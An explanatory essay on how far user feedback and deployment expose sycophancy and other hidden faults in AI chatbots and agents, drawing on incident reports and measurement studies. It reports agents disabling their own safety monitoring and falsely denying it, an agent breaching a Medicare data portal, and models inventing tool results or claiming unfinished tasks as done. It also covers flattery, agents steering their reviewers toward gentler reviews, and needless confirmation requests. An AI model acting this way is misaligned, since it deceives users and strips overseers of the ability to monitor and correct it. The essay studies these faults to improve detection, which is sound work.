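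The screenshots were also easy to fake. Google said in its response, *AI Overviews*, that people had shared real errors along with a very large number of faked screenshots. An outsider who saw one on social media couldn't always check it by repeating the search, because Google might already have changed the answer. Google also said in the post that people were more satisfied with their search results when they had AI Overviews. As with GPT-4o, users in general gave favourable feedback while some of them publicly mocked the system's faults.

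By Google's account, this was an error rather than approval gaming. According to Gizmodo, the head of Google Search said few serious web pages answered these questions, so the system had drawn on satire and forum jokes. No one has suggested that evaluators rewarded the system for recommending glue.

The second wave came in January 2026, when the Guardian published an investigation of the summaries' health advice. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* reports that the investigation followed concerns from health groups, charities and professionals. In one case, Google told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and could make patients less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

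A patient would have had trouble noticing the mistake, because avoiding fat sounds healthy and most people have heard it recommended for other conditions. Specialists could see the mistake immediately but seldom need such advice. The charities were better placed to notice it because they know the medicine and deal with patients who look things up.

Another search, for the normal results of a liver blood test, produced many numbers that took no account of the patient's sex, ethnicity or nationality. Without a caveat about these differences, a patient could believe that an abnormal result was fine, even if each number was correct for somebody.

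The health advice had the same features as the kinds of approval gaming that are hardest to notice, but the reports don't show that approval caused it. The errors could have come from misreading or shortening the sources. The cases are still useful for comparison because a mistake is equally hard for a reader to notice whatever caused it. Users exposed the glue advice within weeks of the launch. The public investigation of the health advice came about 20 months after the launch, though some of the health answers may have been recent.

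### Bugs and misbehaving agents

Users also noticed when Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August and early September 2025. These faults were technical and unrelated to approval. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) attributed them to three bugs in the systems that ran the models. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

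The stray characters were obvious to anyone who saw them, but a general drop in quality was harder to establish. Anthropic said it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests didn't capture what users were describing. Regular users had information the tests lacked. They knew how well Claude usually did their particular work, so they could tell the company that something had changed, though not what had caused it.

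The public learned about some of the more recent faults from the developer. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September.

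On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) adds that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

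The false denial resembles the misleading work reports that some coding agents write, since both hide something from the person in charge. But nobody has shown that training on approval caused it, and breaking into a data portal is a different kind of misconduct. The cases matter here because ordinary users could not see these faults. A ChatGPT user can see a gushing reply, but not an agent changing the settings of a monitoring system inside the company.

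### What a list of known cases leaves out

The cases differ both in who noticed first and in what gave the fault away:

| Case | Who noticed first, as far as is known | Cue | Was it approval gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers sensed a problem; users identified it in public | An odd tone, then gushing praise | Yes |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users | A missing model and a colder replacement | No, users were protesting against a loss |
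| AI Overviews, 2024 | Users | Advice that most people know is absurd | No, the system repeated jokes and satire |
| AI Overviews on health, 2026 | Health groups, charities and professionals | Medical knowledge | Not shown; known only as errors and omissions |
| Claude's drop in quality, 2025 | Users | Worse answers than usual; stray foreign characters | No, technical bugs |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI told the public | Nothing that ordinary users could see | Not shown; other misconduct |

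The only clear case of approval gaming in the table is also one of the easiest faults to see. This doesn't show that most approval gaming is easy to see, because the public is more likely to discover conspicuous faults. Suppose a company's models have ten conspicuous faults and 90 subtle ones. If the public discovers nine of the conspicuous faults and one of the subtle ones, 90% of the known faults will be conspicuous, compared with only 10% of all the faults. Adding more cases discovered in the same way wouldn't correct this bias.

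Journalists also influence which faults get recorded. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the health advice. Its entry, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), classifies the incident based on a news article, so a fault that no journalist covers is unlikely to enter a list of this kind. Journalists are more likely to report on screenshots of flattery than on a slightly incomplete answer about a lease.

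Lists of public incidents also leave out the faults that developers find and fix before release, which makes internal testing look worse than it is. Even the column for who noticed first depends on what companies choose to publish. If OpenAI hadn't mentioned its testers' unease, the GPT-4o update would look like a fault only the public noticed.

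## How much approval gaming deployment can catch

The list of known cases can't show how much subtle approval gaming it omits. It is more useful to ask whether subtle faults would eventually be noticed anyway and, if not, what could find them.

People who favour relying on deployment have several reasons to think approval gaming would be noticed. Some users are experts, and people may later notice the consequences of bad advice. Customers pay for results and can leave if they don't get them. Developers can also study how people use a model without waiting for complaints.

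### Experts, consequences and paying customers

Experts can expose errors without filing a report. An accountant who finds a mistake in a chatbot's table will probably type in a correction and carry on. Her correction stays in the conversation, so a developer who searched for corrections like hers would learn about many unreported errors. The search would still miss errors in conversations with people who know no accounting, who most need the table to be right.

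Users don't always learn from the consequences of bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Some users had come back and described what happened next. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. In another 50 or so, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other false ideas that Claude had endorsed. Some of them lost money or damaged relationships, but most went on believing and didn't connect the harm to bad advice.

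Paying customers push companies to fix the faults they can see. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects the more noticeable kinds of overselling to improve fairly quickly, because they get in the way of commercial work. He is sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the kinds that are harder to measure. Credence goods have the same problem, because customers can't reject a product over a fault they don't know about.

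How far the benefit spreads depends on how a company makes the fix. If it collects better training examples only for tasks that sell well and are easy to check, Dana's bakery review may not improve. She will benefit from programmers' complaints if the company instead finds a method that makes the model more candid in general.

### Faults that training hides

Critics of iterative deployment argue that approval training undermines it by removing the faults that evaluators see and leaving the ones they miss, so developers see less and less to correct. They compare this to a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on her screen. The programmers will fix some bugs, but they can also earn the bonus by making the software fail silently. If the company promotes whoever has the fewest error messages, habits that hide errors will spread even if nobody plans it.

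Suppose a model makes 100 visible and 100 hidden errors in every million answers. A round of training fixes 70 of the visible errors, turns 20 into hidden ones and leaves 10 as they were. The total falls by 35%, from 200 to 130, but visible errors fall by 90%, so anyone counting only visible errors will overestimate the improvement.

Defenders of approval training can point out that the model in this example did improve. They object to asking whether the process "works" or "fails", because the same training fixes some faults and hides others, and they care about how many it fixes relative to how many it hides. The critics reply that companies will fix whatever customers notice anyway, so people who worry about AI should focus on the faults customers miss. It remains open how many faults ordinary complaints would miss but slightly better feedback would catch, though the critics think there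 are few.

The evidence favours the defenders on the first point. In the original reading experiment, approval training made wrong answers more convincing. When researchers repaired the experiment, training made the model considerably more accurate. But nobody measured what proportion of its remaining errors were convincing.

### Faults that don't delay a release

Some critics are more concerned about the people who decide when to release a model. A company's leaders may delay a release over a problem they understand but not over one they can't see, so solving the visible problems could bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the hidden ones. On this view, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because the leaders will then delay the release until somebody solves it.

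The GPT-4o update partly fits this account, since OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy only after the public outcry.

But the same case counts against the argument, because OpenAI's staff and users had already recognised the flattery, but this didn't delay anything. To cause a delay, it seems a fault must also appear in a test that the company has agreed to act on.

A more general reply is that people should be suspicious of any argument that something useful shouldn't be done because others will respond badly. Reducing flattery improves a chatbot, whatever its owner does next. Another is that researchers may have to solve the visible problem first to learn how to solve the hidden one. Methods developed against flattery might also help with missing caveats, but this has to be shown case by case.

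### What is likely to persist

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the misbehaviour he had seen in agents would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using them. He estimated about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

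These forecasts cover tasks as demanding for future models as his tasks were for the models of the time. This condition matters because he sees most of the trouble near the limit of what a model can do. If a company repeats the same test every year, newer models may stop showing the fault on it while customers still see it in the harder work they now attempt.

He thinks similar misbehaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can test the result, and checking the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. He expects the same, with less confidence, on tasks where a quick review by an expert with AI help isn't enough.

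His year runs until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's newer models do much better on the company's own tests of whether they summarize honestly, but Claude Fable 5 still often misled users in long file reviews run by other researchers.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a similar argument about AI systems that do AI safety research. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers' approval shapes the research, the surviving errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

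Reviewers may also not think to look for mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The file name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Science usually recovers from undetected errors because later experiments contradict them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this kind of correction, since a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

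That last step applies much less to everyday advice. A bad contract review could ruin Dana's bakery, but the developer could still correct the next model. The earlier steps do apply, because repetition corrects an error only if something eventually contradicts it. If a review leaves out the hotel's right to cancel, nothing may ever contradict it. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to expect hidden errors but doesn't show how many there are.

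### Studying real conversations

Developers can already look for faults that nobody reports by analysing conversations. They can't read millions of chats, and shouldn't read private ones without permission, so they use AI models to grade the chats.

In the study of Claude, one model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry this risk. The most common cause was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software.

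The researchers then looked at how users had rated more than 500,000 other conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where the AI seemed to have led users to actions or moral judgements that were not really their own, and these users had often expressed regret.

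This is the most direct evidence from real use that approval can stay high while a fault goes unnoticed, but it has limits. People rated whole conversations, only some people give ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical reply. The low ratings are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases.

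The study also contains some reassuring evidence about training. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, then selected the ones that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. Although users seemed to prefer problematic answers, selecting with the reward model didn't make such answers much more common. It didn't make them much less common either.

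Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in conversations where people wanted advice about their own lives. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 of this kind. An AI grader judged 9% of them sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

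Users' objections were a poor guide to sycophancy. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of other conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. The objections included criticism of Claude's first assessment, so a developer who treated every objection as evidence of a fault might train the model to give in sooner.

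Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios about relationships. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other kinds of personal advice. This is some evidence that a fix can help beyond the problem that prompted it, though other parts of the training had changed too. The test continued real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, all of which users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it is weaker evidence about sycophancy in unrated conversations.

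### Deception in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's graders can see something that users can't, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this to count several kinds of misleading behaviour in ChatGPT. Their figures for two successive models, per 100,000 replies, are:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
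|---|---|---|
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claims to have had experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Misstates or invents the result of using a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| States something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
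| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Claims to have finished a task that it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |

An ordinary user has a good chance of noticing the first three, because promised work never arrives, needless questions are annoying, and a chatbot that says it visited Rome can't have done so. All three became less common. The other five are harder to see from the reply, and they either became more common or hardly changed.

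This is what one would expect if companies mainly fix what users notice, but the comparison covers only two models. The division into visible and hidden faults is also rough, since some unfinished tasks are obvious. Rates often varied as much during one model's time in use as between models, so the small differences mean little. The threefold rise in false statements about tools is harder to dismiss. The study doesn't establish whether approval training caused any of these behaviours.

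The graders' access to the reasoning also has a drawback, because they count a false statement as fabricated only if the reasoning reveals the fabrication. If a model mistakes Dana's unpaid invoices for cash, that doesn't count. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less openly. According to OpenAI, the sample included only users who allow the company to use their data. The researchers also left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the graders would not have seen Dana's review, which had the hotel's contract attached.

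Ordinary factual errors are far more common than these deceptions. In a separate check of ChatGPT answers with web browsing turned on, OpenAI found at least one major false claim in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 11.6% of those from gpt-5-main, a later model. Both models are now old, and a factual error isn't necessarily gaming. Still, GPT-4o became notorious for flattery, which suggests that the volume of complaints is a poor guide to which fault is more common.

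The main purpose of the OpenAI study was to find faults before release. The researchers took the openings of real conversations, had the new model write the next reply in each, and graded the results. They concluded that this would have exposed the calculator trick before it first reached the public in GPT-5.1. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases of the trick per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was about 21 times as high. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real system, and they may be able to reduce those differences.

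Rare faults are harder to catch, because a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues calculated that their check of 700,000 real conversations should reveal any new misbehaviour that occurs more than about three times in 100,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the graders recognise any new type that appears at least ten times, but they may not recognise a subtle omission.

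Outsiders can do a weaker version of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers' typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may not have shared the most sensitive ones, and that people now use AI differently.

### Following up on advice

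A conversation usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice was good. Anthropic proposes interviewing people afterwards about what they did, but has not yet reported results. Interviewers could learn that Dana's bank account was empty, which she might never mention to the chatbot, but they would have trouble establishing why. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had also turned to other sources of support, so even a clear success or failure may have little to do with Claude.

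Companies could deal with this by changing the tests they already run. When a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a model, it could ask both groups which answers they liked and, three months later, how things turned out. A difference between the groups would be due to the model or to chance. This should work for common faults whose effects appear fairly quickly, such as bad cash-flow tables.

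Deployment would be a poor way to catch missing warnings. If leaving out a warning harms one person in 200, about five of every 1,000 people who got the incomplete advice would be harmed, and the company would have to find them among everyone whose plans went wrong for other reasons. The harm might also take months to appear, as when a hotel cancels a booking in the fourth month.

### Changing who asks

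Some users already check whether a model is just agreeing with them by asking again without giving their opinion, and a company can do this systematically. It could ask Dana's question about the discount as someone who believes it breaks even, as someone who believes it loses money, and as someone with no opinion. All three versions should get the same answer.

Anthropic found that Claude was more sycophantic when users objected, but people may object more in conversations where it is hard to be neutral. Giving the model the same conversation with and without the objection would show whether the objection itself increases sycophancy.

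The identities can include traits other than opinions, such as gullibility. In the experiment where small models learned to encourage only gullible users, testers could have exposed the difference by varying the description of the user, but would have found nothing by testing with one standard user. However, testers have to think of the right description, and a real chatbot may have information about a person that no short description includes.

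Some differences between answers are legitimate, since a pharmacist and a man with a sore knee may need different explanations of the same drug. Comparing answers also misses any fault that appears in all of them. If the chatbot never mentions the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin, its answers will be consistent but incomplete. Someone has to know what the answer should contain to notice the omission.

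### Expert review

A company could pay pharmacists, accountants and lawyers to check a random sample of answers in their fields. These reviewers would see the questions that laypeople ask, which experts rarely ask for themselves. OpenAI's expert testers are a partial precedent, but they chatted with the model themselves rather than reviewing other people's conversations.

The obstacle is the number of answers reviewers would have to read. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious omission, and the reviewers do as well as the experts who checked AI assessments of teaching, who caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In a sample of 5,000 answers, the reviewers would find about two of the five omissions and raise about 500 false alarms. A second round of review could remove most of the false alarms but would add expense. Sampling only questions about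 blood thinners would find more omissions per hour, but someone must first suspect a problem there.

The company can also estimate how many errors its expert reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 100 known errors in the sample, and the reviewers find 44 of them along with 22 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the sample contains about 50 real errors. This estimate is probably too low for approval gaming, since training may have left errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a tougher version, in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help.

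### AI reviewers

AI reviewers cost much less than experts, and all the conversation studies depend on them. Their success varies with their instructions. Greenblatt found that they were much more likely to miss cheating if their instructions didn't mention it. He estimates that tailoring instructions and reviews to his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

He also found that reviewers could misjudge progress. Agents that cheated and exaggerated achieved less, but their work looked better. When agents set up their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that led to gentler reviews. In projects that already used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next, later reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging overall quality. This could be the same effect that approval training has on human evaluators, where the work gradually adapts to whatever the reviewer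 overlooks.

Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each one finds 60% of the false claims in a report. Two that err independently will together find 84%, and five will find 99%. If they all have the same blind spots, five will still find only 60%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to have many blind spots in common, because they share training data, methods and sometimes the same model. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was both the judge and the model being judged. The company checked a small number of the verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had allowed it to read.

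### What a fall in complaints means

Suppose users complain that a chatbot calls every business plan visionary. The company releases a new version, and complaints fall by 90%. The new version may have learned to tell good plans from bad ones, or it may just call every plan "commercially sound" instead.

Complaints can also fall because fewer people use the chatbot, or because users get used to the fault or give up reporting it. The mix of people who give feedback can also change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people will report basic failures, so other problems will make up a larger share of feedback even if they become no more common.

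A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. Common Dreams reported on a study of users' posts on X that found nearly 700 incidents of apparent scheming by AI agents between October 2025 and March 2026, with a nearly fivefold increase over the period. Agents may have become less honest, but more people may also have been using them or posting about them.

To tell whether a fault has gone or has only become less visible, a company needs its actual frequency in a random sample of answers, measured in the same way before and after the change. With invented figures, the two possibilities look like this:

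| Per 100,000 answers | Before | After, if the fault is mostly gone | After, if it is only less visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers with the fault | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Complaints per 100 faulty answers | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The company could submit business plans that experts already know are bad and count how many the chatbot endorses. If the chatbot called a bad plan "commercially sound" instead of "visionary", the count would not fall.

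When the company relies on graders, it must also check that they haven't been fooled in the same way as the users. Suppose graders catch 80% of clumsy errors and 40% of polished ones. If a model makes 250 clumsy errors, the graders will find 200. If its successor makes 250 polished errors, they will find 100, and the company will report that it has halved the problem. To correct for this, the company can have experts establish the right answers for a sample of the new model's work, then measure what share of the errors in that sample the graders catch. Dividing the number of errors the graders found by that share gives an estimate of the total. In this example, 100 divided by 0.4 is 250, the same number of errors as before.
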